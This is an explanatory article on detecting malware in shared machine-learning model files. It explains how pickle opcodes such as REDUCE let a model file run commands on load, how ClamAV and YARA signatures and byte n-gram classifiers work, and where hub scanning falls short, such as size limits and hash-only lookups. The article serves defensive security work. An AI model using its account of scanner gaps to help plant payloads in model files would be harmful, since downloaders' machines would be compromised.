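# Scanning Shared Machine-Learning Model Files for Malware with Byte Signatures and Byte N-grams

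## Model files, pickle and the scanners that check them

Most users of a trained machine-learning model get it as one or a few files that someone else made. These files consist almost entirely of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The rest tells the loading software how to arrange the weights into a working model. People share these files on model hubs, websites where anyone can upload or download models. Hugging Face runs the largest hub.

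Some model formats hold only data. Others include a short program, written by whoever made the file, that the loading software must run to rebuild the model. An attacker can therefore publish a file that loads like any other model but also runs the attacker's commands on the downloader's computer. The part of the file that does this is called the payload. Python's pickle format is the main example. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports, citing earlier work, that pickle accounts for 95% of the malicious models observed on Hugging Face.

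Hugging Face scans uploads for such payloads. Some of its scanners interpret the program inside the file. Others only compare the file's bytes with patterns from known malware, and how much they can detect depends a good deal on how the files are built.

### A pickle is a small program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can be anything a Python program holds in memory, from a single number to a whole neural network. Python's pickle module saves an object as a sequence of instructions, or opcodes. To load the object, a small interpreter inside Python, called the pickle machine, rebuilds it by carrying out these instructions in order. Ohayon and colleagues count 68 opcodes. Each is a single byte, and some are followed by an argument, such as a number or a piece of text.

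The pickle machine keeps a stack, a pile of values where instructions add to the top or take from it. It also keeps a memo, a numbered store for values that the program may use again. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, according to *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 post by the security firm Trail of Bits. When it reaches the opcode STOP, it returns the value on top of the stack.

The same post traces a harmless pickle of the list `[1, '2', {3: 4}]`, which holds a number, a piece of text and a dictionary with one entry. The pickle program has fifteen instructions.

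| Opcode | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO | Notes the version of the format | empty |
| FRAME | Notes how many bytes follow | empty |
| EMPTY_LIST | Adds an empty list | `[]` |
| MEMOIZE | Copies the list into the memo | `[]` |
| MARK | Adds a marker | `[]`, marker |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 1 | `[]`, marker, `1` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE | Adds the text '2' | `[]`, marker, `1`, `'2'` |
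| MEMOIZE | Copies the text into the memo | `[]`, marker, `1`, `'2'` |
| EMPTY_DICT | Adds an empty dictionary | `[]`, marker, `1`, `'2'`, `{}` |
| MEMOIZE | Copies the dictionary into the memo | `[]`, marker, `1`, `'2'`, `{}` |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 3 | `[]`, marker, `1`, `'2'`, `{}`, `3` |
| BININT1 | Adds the number 4 | `[]`, marker, `1`, `'2'`, `{}`, `3`, `4` |
| SETITEM | Puts 3 and 4 into the dictionary as an entry | `[]`, marker, `1`, `'2'`, `{3: 4}` |
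| APPENDS | Moves everything above the marker into the list | `[1, '2', {3: 4}]` |
| STOP | Hands back the list | empty |

On disk this is compact. Python's documentation lists the pickle of an even simpler object, the pair `(1, 2)`, which takes ten bytes. The instruction that pushes a small number onto the stack is the letter K followed by the number, and the last byte is a full stop, the code for STOP.

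A program can read a pickle's instructions without running them. Python's pickletools module lists the opcodes without executing them, and the documentation calls this the safer option for a file from an untrusted source. Every tool that inspects pickles without loading them does some version of this.

### How loading comes to run code

The pickle machine can build the basic values in the list above by itself, but models also contain objects of classes defined in libraries such as PyTorch, and building those requires outside code. *Pickle Scanning*, a page of Hugging Face's hub documentation, gives the harmless example of an object of a class called `Data` with one attribute, `important_stuff`, whose value is the text "42". Its pickle is 62 bytes long. The first instructions put the name of the class's module and the name of the class on the stack. The opcode STACK_GLOBAL then takes both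 names off the stack, imports the class they refer to, and puts the class on the stack. NEWOBJ makes an empty object of that class, a few more instructions build a dictionary holding the attribute, and BUILD copies the dictionary into the object. The file contains the class's name but not its code, so the computer that loads the file must already have the code. An older opcode, GLOBAL, does the same thing as STACK_GLOBAL but reads the two names straight from the file.

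Restoring some objects also takes a function call, which a Python class can specify in a method called `__reduce__`. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a toy library that stores the numbers in a tensor (an array of weights) outside the pickle. The tensor's `__reduce__` method returns the name of a separate file and a function that reads weights from it. When Python saves the tensor, it writes the function's name and the file's name into the pickle. When Python loads the pickle, an import opcode fetches the function, other opcodes put the file's name on the stack, and the opcode REDUCE calls the function with that name as its argument and leaves the result on the stack.

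The format does not limit which function REDUCE can call. If the pickle names a function that passes a command to the operating system, REDUCE runs the command with all the rights of the person who opened the file. A pickle cannot carry the definition of a new function, but this gives little protection because it can carry text, and Python has built-in functions that run text as code.

REDUCE is the most direct way for a pickle to run code, but not the only one. Importing a module for the first time runs its top-level code, so an import can do harm even if nothing is called afterwards. Ohayon and colleagues list six opcodes through which a pickle can run code, since several others also create objects, which runs whatever code the class executes on creation. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes the opcodes that change existing objects, on the grounds that these can reach objects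 outside the model. But those opcodes include SETITEM and APPENDS, which the harmless list also needed, so knowing which opcodes a pickle contains is not enough to tell whether it is malicious.

Pickle is meant to work this way. A format that can save nearly any Python object has to be able to fetch classes and call functions, and most saved objects would not load without that ability. Python's *pickle* documentation therefore makes users responsible for managing the danger: "Only unpickle data you trust." Security researchers have publicised the problem since at least 2011.

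Kellas and colleagues cite reports of pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. They also cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. Avoiding unknown publishers is only a partial defence. Ohayon and colleagues point out that attackers can use leaked access keys or take over a well-known repository to publish under a trusted name, and that other software may fetch a model without telling its user.

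### What a PyTorch file contains

Most pickles on a hub sit inside something else. PyTorch, the library that dominates model development, saves a model as a ZIP archive, a container that wraps several smaller files into one. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) gives the contents:

- `data.pkl`, the pickle, which describes the saved object but leaves out the weights;
- `data/`, a folder with the weights as raw numbers, one file for each block of storage;
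- `byteorder` and `version`, two short notes that the loader uses.

The pickle is a small part of a PyTorch model file. The weights of a seven-billion-weight model take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the pickle records little more than names, shapes and number types. PyTorch does not compress the archive, so the pickle's bytes normally appear in the file just as the pickle module wrote them. Qin and colleagues note that other machine-learning software wraps its pickles in other archive and compression formats, where the bytes may look quite different.

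A pickle's imports depend on what the author saved. PyTorch recommends saving only the "state dict", a dictionary that maps the name of each layer's weights to their values, which needs few imports. Saving the whole model, including its structure, adds imports for every class the model uses. The person who downloads it then needs no separate file to describe the structure, but the extra imports make harmless files look more like harmful ones.

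Two newer formats avoid the embedded program. A safetensors file, as *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes it, has a header in JSON (a text format for data) followed by the raw weights, and the loader rejects a file with bytes that the header does not account for. People mostly use GGUF files to run language models on their own computers. A GGUF file has a larger metadata table, which can include a template for formatting conversations, and its loaders ignore any bytes after the last weights.

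### How many models, and how much pickle

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. A repository is a folder that holds one model's files, often in several versions. Other hubs are much smaller, with about 1,700 models in the ONNX model zoo and fewer than 100 on PyTorch Hub, according to Ohayon and colleagues. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report.

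Estimates of how common pickle files are differ widely. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. Qin and colleagues used nearly the same threshold and found pickle in only 9.3% (929 of 10,023). The main reason is probably age, since Qin and colleagues counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age. Method also matters, because Kellas and colleagues went by file extension, and Qin and colleagues found that some files with suspect extensions load without pickle.

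Pickle seems to be becoming less common among new popular models, but the old ones are still in use. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded repositories date from 2022, the year Hugging Face released safetensors. Kellas and colleagues put downloads of repositories with pickle files at over 2.1 billion a month. About 1.7 billion of those went to repositories that also offer safetensors, where the user may never have opened the pickle. Repositories with only pickle had over 400 million. Among new popular repositories, 9.3% still accounted for 9,544 pickle files, some of them from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

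### What Hugging Face runs on each upload

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file in a repository at each commit. Five checks contribute to the results users see.

- ClamAV is an open-source antivirus program that Cisco maintains. It searches files of any type for byte signatures, fixed byte patterns that mark known malware. Hugging Face's page on pickle still has a line to the effect that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, but Cisco has since extended it to loading risks in `.pt` and `.pkl` files.
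- picklescan is an import scanner. It reads a pickle's opcodes without running them, collects the imports, and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous ones.
- Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, covers pickle, Keras (another machine-learning library) and other formats. It treats any code execution as unsafe, whatever the intent. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, and on that policy many of these need not be attacks.
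- JFrog's scanner takes nearly the opposite line. When it finds code in a model file, it analyses the code for signs of malicious use, with the aim of raising fewer false alarms.
- VirusTotal is a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus engines. Since October 2025, as VirusTotal (2025) announced, its results have appeared on Hugging Face's file pages with a link to the public report. Carreira and Quintero, in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, describe a check against VirusTotal's malware database that shows whether anyone has analysed or flagged the file before. A file that is new to VirusTotal would have no earlier verdict to show.

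Guardian and JFrog can thus disagree about a file while each is right by its own standard.

The hub shows a file's scan verdict on a badge. Beside each pickle, it also lists the imports that picklescan found and highlights the suspicious ones. If any file fails, the hub shows a warning for the whole repository. For example, *malicious-models-repo*, which one user uploaded, has a notice that six files are unsafe, and the hub lists the one function that a 67-byte pickle there imports. These are only warnings, and users can still download the files. A missing badge means little, because the scan may be waiting, running or broken. Of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues found, 685 had no valid result. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 of the other 8,859 as safe, 2,998 as "caution" and 21 as unsafe. A user who took "caution" seriously would have to check about a third of those 8,859 files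 by hand.

### The question for byte patterns

A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious files that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Many papers instead report the false-negative rate, which is 100% minus the detection rate. The detection and false-alarm rates mean little alone, since a scanner that flags every file detects every attack but also flags every harmless file.

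When malicious files are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. Suppose the 21 unsafe files were the only malicious ones among those 8,859, and a scanner caught all of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would also flag about 88 harmless files, so about four in five of its alarms would be wrong.

For filters that look only at bytes, an analyst can write byte signatures, or a program can learn from examples which byte n-grams (runs of n consecutive bytes) tend to occur in malicious files. For example, the ten-byte pickle of `(1, 2)` contains seven n-grams of length four. Either kind of filter can work on any file format without interpreting opcodes. The question is whether such a filter can detect enough malicious model files to be useful when the attacker chooses the bytes, with a false-alarm rate low enough for a hub of three million repositories.

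## How byte signatures are written and matched

Antivirus makers long ago agreed to have their products report a particular harmless file as a virus, so that people can check an installation without handling real malware. EICAR, the European institute that distributes the file, defines it in *Download Anti Malware Testfile* as a string of 68 printable characters. The string is also a small DOS program that prints the message EICAR-STANDARD-ANTIVIRUS-TEST-FILE! when run. The message makes up about half of the string and starts at offset 28, meaning that 28 bytes come before it. Hugging Face uses a repository of EICAR files as its example of an infected upload. The test file also works well for comparing the kinds of signature that ClamAV accepts.

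### Whole-file hashes

The strictest signature matches one exact file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and two different files practically never give the same number unless someone builds them to. ClamAV's *File hash signatures* describes a format with three fields: the hash, the file's size in bytes and a name for the malware. With the MD5 hash that Hexacorn's *A few things about EICAR that you may be not aware of* lists, a signature for the test file would be:

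`44d88612fea8a8f36de82e1278abb02f:68:Example.Eicar`

Including the size saves work, because the engine can ignore the signature for files of any other length.

A whole-file hash signature almost never raises a false alarm, but it stops matching when a single byte of the file changes. The EICAR test string is 68 bytes long, but the file that contains it in mcpotato's *eicar_test_file* on Hugging Face is 70 bytes, probably because of a line ending. The two extra bytes give the file a different hash. Changing one weight among billions in a model file also changes its hash.

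Carreira and Quintero explain that Hugging Face looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's database without sending the file's contents, so the check cannot recognise a slightly changed copy of a known file.

ClamAV also caches the hashes of files it has found clean so that it can skip scanning them again. As of version 1.5, this cache uses SHA2-256 instead of MD5, according to the release notes (ClamAV, 2025). People can deliberately construct two files with the same MD5 hash, so it is unsafe to trust a file because its MD5 hash matches that of a clean file.

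### Byte strings and wildcards

A looser signature looks for a run of bytes inside the file. ClamAV writes the bytes in hexadecimal, with two digits for each byte, so the letters EICAR become 45 49 43 41 52. ClamAV's *Extended signature format* puts the name first, then a number for the type of file, the position, and the bytes:

`Example.Eicar:0:*:45494341522d5354414e44415244`

This signature finds EICAR-STANDARD at any position (the asterisk) in any type of file (the zero). It matches the 70-byte copy as well as the original, but it also falsely flags any article that quotes the string. If 28 replaces the asterisk, the string has to start at that offset, and most such articles no longer match. An analyst can also count the offset back from the end of the file or allow a range of offsets, as in `10,5`, which covers 10 to 15.

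Wildcards leave parts of the pattern open. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* lists these, among others:

- `??` matches any one byte, and `a?` any byte whose first hexadecimal digit is a;
- `{n-m}` matches a gap of between n and m bytes, and `*` a gap of any length;
- `(aa|bb)` matches either of two alternatives, and an exclamation mark before the bracket matches anything except them.

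The signature `4549434152??5354414e44415244` matches EICAR and STANDARD with any single byte between them. It would still match if someone replaced the hyphen in EICAR-STANDARD with an underscore, but a signature for the fixed string would not. YARA, a separate pattern-matching tool popular among malware analysts, has much the same wildcards, gaps and alternatives. Its rules can also contain plain text and regular expressions, a more general notation for text patterns.

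### Combinations of strings

A single string is often weak evidence of malware. In *Compound Signatures*, MacDonald, who develops a malware scanner for Linux servers, gives the example of malicious web scripts. Such a script may use several functions that harmless scripts also use, so a pattern for any one of them raises false alarms. A rule that requires two particular functions and any two of five other patterns is much more specific.

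ClamAV's *Logical signatures* describes how to write such rules with up to 64 strings. The strings have numbers, starting from zero, and a formula combines them with "and" (`&`), "or" (`|`) and counts. For example, `(0|1|2)>5,2` requires more than five matches among the first three strings, from at least two different ones. A count of `=0` means that a string must be absent. The rule can also limit the file's size, its type and the container it came from. For the test file, a logical signature could be:

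`Example.Eicar;Engine:51-255,Target:0,FileSize:68-128;0&1;28:4549434152;46494c45`

It requires EICAR at offset 28, FILE anywhere, and a length of 68 to 128 bytes. The upper limit comes from EICAR's definition, which allows spaces, tabs and line endings after the string up to a total of 128 characters. The engine numbers restrict the signature to versions of ClamAV that support the size condition. The same rule in YARA is easier to read:

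```
rule example_eicar {
  strings:
    $a = "EICAR"
    $b = "FILE"
  condition:
    $a at 28 and $b and filesize >= 68 and filesize <= 128
}
```

EC-Council's tutorial *Mastering YARA Rules* builds its own rule for the EICAR test file from the word EICAR, the file's full text and a hexadecimal pattern with wildcards. ClamAV has accepted YARA rules since version 0.99, so an analyst can use either YARA's notation or ClamAV's own.

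| Signature | Standard file | 70-byte copy | Copy with underscores for hyphens | Long article quoting the string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-file hash | match | no match | no match | no match |
| Fixed string, any position | match | match | no match | match |
| String with a wildcard, any position | match | match | match | match |
| Logical signature above | match | match | match | no match |

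In this example the logical signature does best, because the analyst could loosen the strings and then use position and length to exclude the article. Joining conditions with "and" narrows a signature, while joining them with "or" widens it.

Since version 1.5, ClamAV has recorded matches for signatures whose names start with "Weak." without raising an alarm. The developers plan to let other signatures depend on these matches, including matches in files inside the one being scanned.

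### Checking many patterns in one pass

To find every occurrence of every pattern in one pass through a file, scanning engines use an automaton that Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975. Checking a million patterns one by one at every position in a 10 GB file would take about 10^16 comparisons.

Before scanning, the engine arranges the patterns in a tree, where patterns that start with the same bytes share a branch. Each node in the tree represents a prefix, meaning the opening bytes of at least one pattern. While scanning, the engine tracks the longest prefix that matches the most recent bytes read. If the next byte does not continue that prefix, the engine follows a precomputed link to the next longest prefix that still matches, so it never has to go back in the file.

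Suppose the patterns are STAND, ANTI and TEST, and the text is INSTANTIATE.

| Letter read | Longest pattern beginning at the end of the text | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| I, N | none | No pattern starts with these letters |
| S | S | |
| T | ST | |
| A | STA | |
| N | STAN | |
| T | ANT | STAND needs a D here, so the engine falls back to AN and adds T |
| I | ANTI | Match |
| A | A | |
| T | T | |
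| E | TE | The text ends before TEST is complete |

Each byte scanned lengthens the current beginning by at most one byte, and each fallback shortens it by at least one, so there can be no more fallbacks than bytes. The engine therefore takes at most about 2N steps to scan N bytes, however many patterns it has, plus a little more time to report the matches.

Matching many patterns mainly takes more memory. According to MacDonald, ClamAV's background process uses about 1 GB. MITRE's *File Content Rules*, an entry in a catalogue of defensive techniques, warns that signature libraries can grow until they slow scanning down, and that some vendors have to delete old signatures. ClamAV did this in 2025, and expected its main database file to shrink from 163 MB in September to about 80 MB in December, and its daily one from 62 MB to about 22 MB, according to its 2025 notice on retiring signatures.

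Patterns with wildcards do not fit directly into such a tree. Engines therefore store a fixed fragment of each pattern in the tree and compare the full pattern only where that fragment occurs. YARA calls these fragments atoms and limits them to four bytes. For the string EICAR-STANDARD, the atom might be ICAR, and YARA would compare the surrounding bytes wherever ICAR occurs in the file. ClamAV splits a pattern at most of its variable-length gaps and requires at least two adjacent fixed bytes in each part.

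The choice of fragment, or atom, affects speed. Four zero bytes would be a poor atom for model files, which often contain long runs of zeros, because each occurrence would trigger a full comparison. Regular expressions are slower still, so ClamAV runs one only after other strings in the same signature have matched. By default, it does not run them on files above 100 MB.

### Identifying and unpacking files

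Compression changes bytes, so a pattern for a payload will usually not match a compressed copy of it. A scanner has to find out what kind of file it has and unpack it. The release notes for ClamAV 1.5 show how its engine does this:

1. It determines the basic type from the file's contents, and may refine this later.
2. It computes the file's hash and can skip a file that it recently found clean.
3. It matches patterns against the bytes and runs a parser for the file type, which extracts any files inside.
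4. It treats each extracted file as a new layer and repeats the steps.

ClamAV also searches inside files for the starting bytes of other known file types, even in unexpected places. Since version 1.5, it has matched these embedded files against its patterns the same way it matches extracted files.

EICAR offers two archives to test this, a 184-byte ZIP containing the test file and a 308-byte ZIP containing the first ZIP. A ZIP with a single file named `eicar.com` needs 116 bytes for its headers. In the smaller archive, that leaves 68 bytes, exactly the length of the test string, so the string must be stored uncompressed. A search of the raw archive would therefore find the text EICAR-STANDARD, but 39 bytes later than in the original file, so a signature that requires offset 28 would miss it until the engine extracted the file. PyTorch's archives are also uncompressed, so a fixed string can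 match in the archive itself, but a condition on position or size only makes sense for the extracted pickle.

Some files also go through normalisation, which removes unimportant differences. For HTML, ClamAV changes all letters to lower case and simplifies the spacing before it applies HTML signatures. The ClamAV manual recommends writing signatures for the innermost unpacked file, so that they still match when someone packs the same content with another tool. Unpacking helps only with formats that the engine can open. MITRE notes that simple signatures cannot match content that is encoded, encrypted or heavily disguised.

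The unpacking code is also a risk, since it processes files that attackers made. ClamAV (2026) lists ten numbered security flaws fixed in version 1.5.5, released on 18 November, including eight in code that parses or unpacks particular formats. An earlier flaw, fixed in August, let a crafted ZIP archive make the engine write outside its allotted memory.

Version 1.5 also recognises some AI model files as a separate file type, which earlier versions classified as binary data. Pattern matching does not depend on this file typing, and according to Cisco the signatures for AI models, including those for pickle, work with older versions too.

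### How often a pattern matches by chance

Model files are unusual for a virus scanner because they can be very large and consist mostly of numbers, whose bytes may match a signature by chance. If every byte were random, with all 256 values equally likely, a given string of n bytes would match at any one position with probability 1/256^n. A file of N bytes has almost N positions, so the expected number of chance matches is about N/256^n, or 10^10/256^n for a 10 GB file.

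| Length of string | Expected chance matches, one string | Expected chance matches, a million different strings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bytes | 150,000 | 10 billion (from all 65,536 possible strings) |
| 4 bytes | 2.3 | 2.3 million |
| 6 bytes | 0.000036 | 36 |
| 8 bytes | 5 × 10^-10 | 0.0005 |

A single four-byte string would thus occur at least once in about 90% of such files. A single six-byte string would rarely match by chance, but a database of a million of them would produce about 36 false matches per file. With eight-byte strings, a database of that size would still produce around 540 false matches across a million files of this size. With ten-byte strings, it would produce fewer than 0.01. The test file's 14-byte string, EICAR-STANDARD, is long enough to make a chance match very unlikely.

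Only fixed bytes count towards the length, and a gap of variable length makes matches more likely because the parts can line up in more ways. Suppose a logical signature requires two four-byte strings anywhere in the file. In random 10 GB files, each string occurs by chance in about 90% of files, and both occur in about 81%. If the second string must instead occur within 100 bytes after the first, the expected number of matches per file falls to about 5 × 10^-8. In a large file, requiring both strings therefore adds little protection against chance matches unless they must also be close together or in a small extracted file, such as the pickle without its weights.

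Real weights are not uniformly random, so these figures are only a rough guide. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, one of the two bytes holds the sign, the exponent and the first part of the fraction. For weights with a size between 1/128 and 1/8, that byte takes only 32 of its 256 possible values. If most of a model's weights were in this range, a six-byte pattern that fitted those values could occur several hundred times as often as the formula gives, and other patterns would hardly occur at all. Ordinary words would be rare, because a letter in that position means a weight of 2.5 or more, and few trained weights are that large. Patterns made of zeros, however, will constantly match long runs of zeros.

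### File-size limits

A signature cannot match in a file that the scanner skips, and ClamAV's default limits are low for model files. ClamAV's *clamd.conf*, the manual page for its configuration file, gives these defaults:

| Limit | Default |
|---|---|
| Size of any one file, including files inside archives | 100 MB |
| Total data scanned for one input file, counting the archive and its contents | 400 MB |
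| Levels of nested archives | 17 |
| Files in one container | 10,000 |
| Time for one scan | 2 minutes |

At two bytes per weight, 100 MB holds 50 million weights, which is a small model today. The limit applies to the archive as well as to its contents, so a larger PyTorch file goes unscanned along with its pickle, even if the pickle is only a few kilobytes.

An administrator can raise the file size limit, but not above 2 GB, which holds about a billion weights at two bytes each. The seven-billion-weight model from the previous section is seven times that size. Snyder, a ClamAV developer at Cisco, explained in January 2023 that much of the code stores numbers in 32-bit variables, all of which the developers would have to check and convert before lifting the limit. A signed 32-bit number cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The manual still listed the limit in August 2026, and the release notes since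 July, up to version 1.5.5, include no change to it.

By default, ClamAV gives no alert when a file exceeds a limit, so a user who sees no alert cannot tell whether ClamAV found a large file clean or skipped it. Administrators can turn on an option to flag such files.

For larger files, the ClamAV developers offer a separate program, the Large Archive Scanner, which their announcement describes as a wrapper around the normal scanner for large archives and disk images. Scanning the contents separately would suit PyTorch files, because in a typical seven-billion-weight model the largest block of weights, a table with 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, takes up 262 MB, and the pickle is much smaller. Separate scanning would not help with a large safetensors or GGUF file, because those are not archives and the weights are in one piece.

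Hugging Face has published little about how it scans large files. Neither its scanning documentation nor the announcement by Cisco, which provides the scanning, mentions a size limit. A user asked on Hugging Face's forum how the hub scans such files (*ClamAV - Scanning Files Larger than 2GB*), but the thread shows no reply. Cisco claims that ClamAV checks `.pt` and `.pkl` files in milliseconds. Reading a 10 GB file takes seconds even from a fast disk, so for large models this can be true only if the scanner reads a small part of the file, such as the pickle. In that case, signatures may never be matched against the weights.

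Users report that scans of large uploads sometimes fail. In *model-00078-of-000163.safetensors not marked safe*, aborst asked why the scanner gave an error on one file of the language model DeepSeek-R1. One reply said users could safely ignore the error, and another user had scanned the file locally with ClamAV without errors. The local scan is weak evidence that the file is safe, because the model has about 670 billion weights in 163 files. At roughly one byte per weight, an average file is about 4 GB, twice what ClamAV can scan.

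A failed scan can also look like a detection. In another forum thread, *Why our dataset have unsafe files*, the owners of a collection of compressed text found 267 files marked unsafe with the message "Can't write to file ERROR". A new scan still marked 27 files, this time as valid detections, although the owners said they were plain text. Those may have been false alarms, like an article flagged for quoting the EICAR string, since a large enough collection of text will probably include some that matches a signature.

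## How byte n-gram classifiers are trained

A byte n-gram classifier learns its patterns from example files instead of from an analyst, and it gives each new file a score instead of a match or no match. Training has five steps: cutting the files into n-grams, keeping the useful ones, recording which files contain each one, fitting a weight to each n-gram, and choosing the score that raises an alarm. Most published work deals with Windows programs, and some with PDF and Linux files, so its accuracy figures do not carry over directly to model files.

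### From bytes to features

The program extracts n-grams by sliding a window of n bytes along the file, one byte at a time. The bytes DE AD BE EF give three 2-grams: DEAD, ADBE and BEEF. A file of N bytes gives N − n + 1 n-grams. There are 65,536 possible 2-grams, 4.3 billion possible 4-grams and 281 trillion possible 6-grams.

Few of the n-grams in a training set help a classifier. Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, counted the n-grams in 400,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious. They found 36 billion different 6-grams, of which 88% occurred only once and 99.6% at most 100 times. An n-gram found in only one training file will probably never appear in a new file, so it cannot help to classify one. Very short n-grams are usually too common to be distinctive. The same programs contained 99.9% of all possible 4-grams.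 On a separate collection of malware, a classifier using 6-grams detected 81% of the files and one using 4-grams detected 67%.

The simplest way to choose n-grams, keeping the most common ones, worked best in tests by Raff and colleagues. Using the 200,000 6-grams that occurred in the most files, malicious or not, they got 96.6% accuracy in cross-validation (repeated training with part of the data held back for testing). Choosing n-grams by information gain, a standard measure of how much an n-gram helps predict a file's class, gave 95.2%. Two measures that favour n-grams found in only one class did much worse, at 77% to 85%, probably because such n-grams tend to be rare.

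Each file then becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a one for every selected n-gram it contains. Using n-gram counts instead made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

### Fitting the weights

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which gives each n-gram a weight. A file's score is the sum of the weights of the n-grams it contains, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the score into an estimated probability that the file is malicious. N-grams with positive weights raise this probability, and those with negative weights lower it.

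Training means finding the weights that make a certain total as small as possible. Zak, Raff and Nicholas, in *What Can N-Grams Learn for Malware Detection?*, give it as:

`f(w) = ½ Σ|w_j| + ¼ Σ w_j² + C Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i · score_i))`

The last sum runs over the training files, where y is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a harmless one. It grows when a file's score has the wrong sign. The first two sums run over the weights and penalise large ones, a combination known as the elastic net. The absolute values push the weights of unhelpful n-grams to exactly zero, which removes them from the classifier. The squares let n-grams that occur together share the weight, because with absolute values alone, training tends to pick one of them and drop the rest. A smaller constant C strengthens the penalty relative to the last sum and leaves fewer n-grams.

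Take four training files and three 2-grams:

| File | Class | DEAD | BEEF | 0000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | malicious | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | malicious | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | harmless | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | harmless | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With C = 10, the total is smallest when DEAD has a weight of 2.38, BEEF −2.38 and 0000 zero. This gives a total of 8.8, compared with 27.7 when all three weights are zero. Giving 0000 a weight of 1 would raise the total by about 1.6, because it would add to the penalty and hurt the fit to file 3 more than it helped the fit to file 1. With C = 1, the two non-zero weights shrink to 0.51 and −0.51, and with C at 0.5 or below, all three weights are zero.

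| New file contains | Score | Estimated probability of malware |
|---|---|---|
| DEAD, with or without 0000 | 2.38 | 92% |
| DEAD and BEEF | 0 | 50% |
| none of the three, or only 0000 | 0 | 50% |
| BEEF, with or without 0000 | −2.38 | 8% |

A real classifier works the same way with thousands of n-grams. *Malware Bytes* (Holt and Raff, 2024) describes one that their team built for the US government. It is a list of 6-grams with a weight for each. The program reads a file through a small buffer, adjusts a running score when it finds a listed 6-gram, and takes less time than copying the file. It doesn't parse the file, so a malformed file can't cause a parsing error.

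### Choosing the threshold

In the example, an alarm threshold of 60% would flag only files that contain DEAD without BEEF, while a threshold of 40% would also flag every file about which the classifier has no evidence. To choose a threshold for real use, the trainer can run the classifier on harmless files that were not used in training. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on 100,000 such files, the trainer would set the threshold so that only the 100 highest-scoring files exceed it.

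The best false-alarm rate depends on how the classifier is used. Holt and Raff explain that antivirus makers keep false alarms very low because home users abandon a product that keeps interrupting them. Forensic investigators, who already suspect that a machine is infected, would rather check many harmless files than miss a malicious one.

Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. Because AUC averages over all thresholds, a classifier can have a high AUC and still detect little at the very low false-alarm rates that a scanner for millions of files needs.

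### Counting n-grams in terabytes of files

Fitting the classifier's weights requires only the selected n-grams, but selecting them requires counting all the others too. Counting the 36 billion 6-grams in the 2016 study with a straightforward method would take between 503 and 791 GB of memory. Holt and Raff's team used 12 machines for three weeks to process about 400,000 files. Model files would add many more n-grams to count, since a single 14 GB model has about 14 billion 6-grams, most of them from the model's weights.

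KiloGrams, an algorithm that Raff, Fleming and colleagues (2019), in *KiloGrams*, published, avoids storing the rare n-grams by reading the files twice:

1. On the first pass, a hash function assigns each n-gram to one of about 2.1 billion counters, and the program adds one to that counter. Different n-grams may share a counter, and the program ignores this.
2. The program picks out the k counters with the highest totals, where k is the number of n-grams wanted.
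3. On the second pass, it skips every n-gram whose counter is not among those k, and counts the remaining n-grams individually in a small table.

This works because a few n-grams are extremely common and the great majority are rare, so a high total nearly always means that a common n-gram uses that counter. Some rare n-grams will share the counter and get into the second pass, but if the frequencies fall off steeply enough, the expected number of them is at most 6L/(Bπ²) for L n-grams and B counters. This is about 283,000 for a petabyte of data, few enough to fit in the second pass's table. The counters take 8.6 GB, which fits in a laptop's memory.

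KiloGrams also discards some overlapping n-grams. A 100-byte passage that many files share contains 93 overlapping 8-grams, all equally common and nearly all redundant. KiloGrams keeps an n-gram only if its hash is divisible by a fixed number, which is 2 for 8-grams. An n-gram always has the same hash, so KiloGrams counts either all of its occurrences or none.

On 2 million Windows programs (5 TB), KiloGrams took at most 12 hours, while an earlier program that its developers had tuned for three years took a month. This speed made it possible to test much longer n-grams, and accuracy on those programs fell from 98.2% for 8-grams to 96.0% for 32-grams and 91.9% for 1,024-grams. These results did not support the common belief that longer n-grams would work better.

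### Zipf-Gramming

KiloGrams was still too slow for regular retraining on a larger collection, mainly because each n-gram requires access to a random place in a table of several gigabytes, which the processor cannot fetch in advance. Raff, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Zipf-Gramming*, measured 10 GB of updates per second when a program went through a table of this size in order, and 0.1 GB per second when it accessed the table at random.

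Zipf-Gramming makes far fewer of these jumps. It skips most n-grams at random and collects repeated counts of the rest in a small cache before writing them to the large table. The skips vary in length because program contents often line up at regular intervals, and a fixed step could hit or miss the same positions every time.

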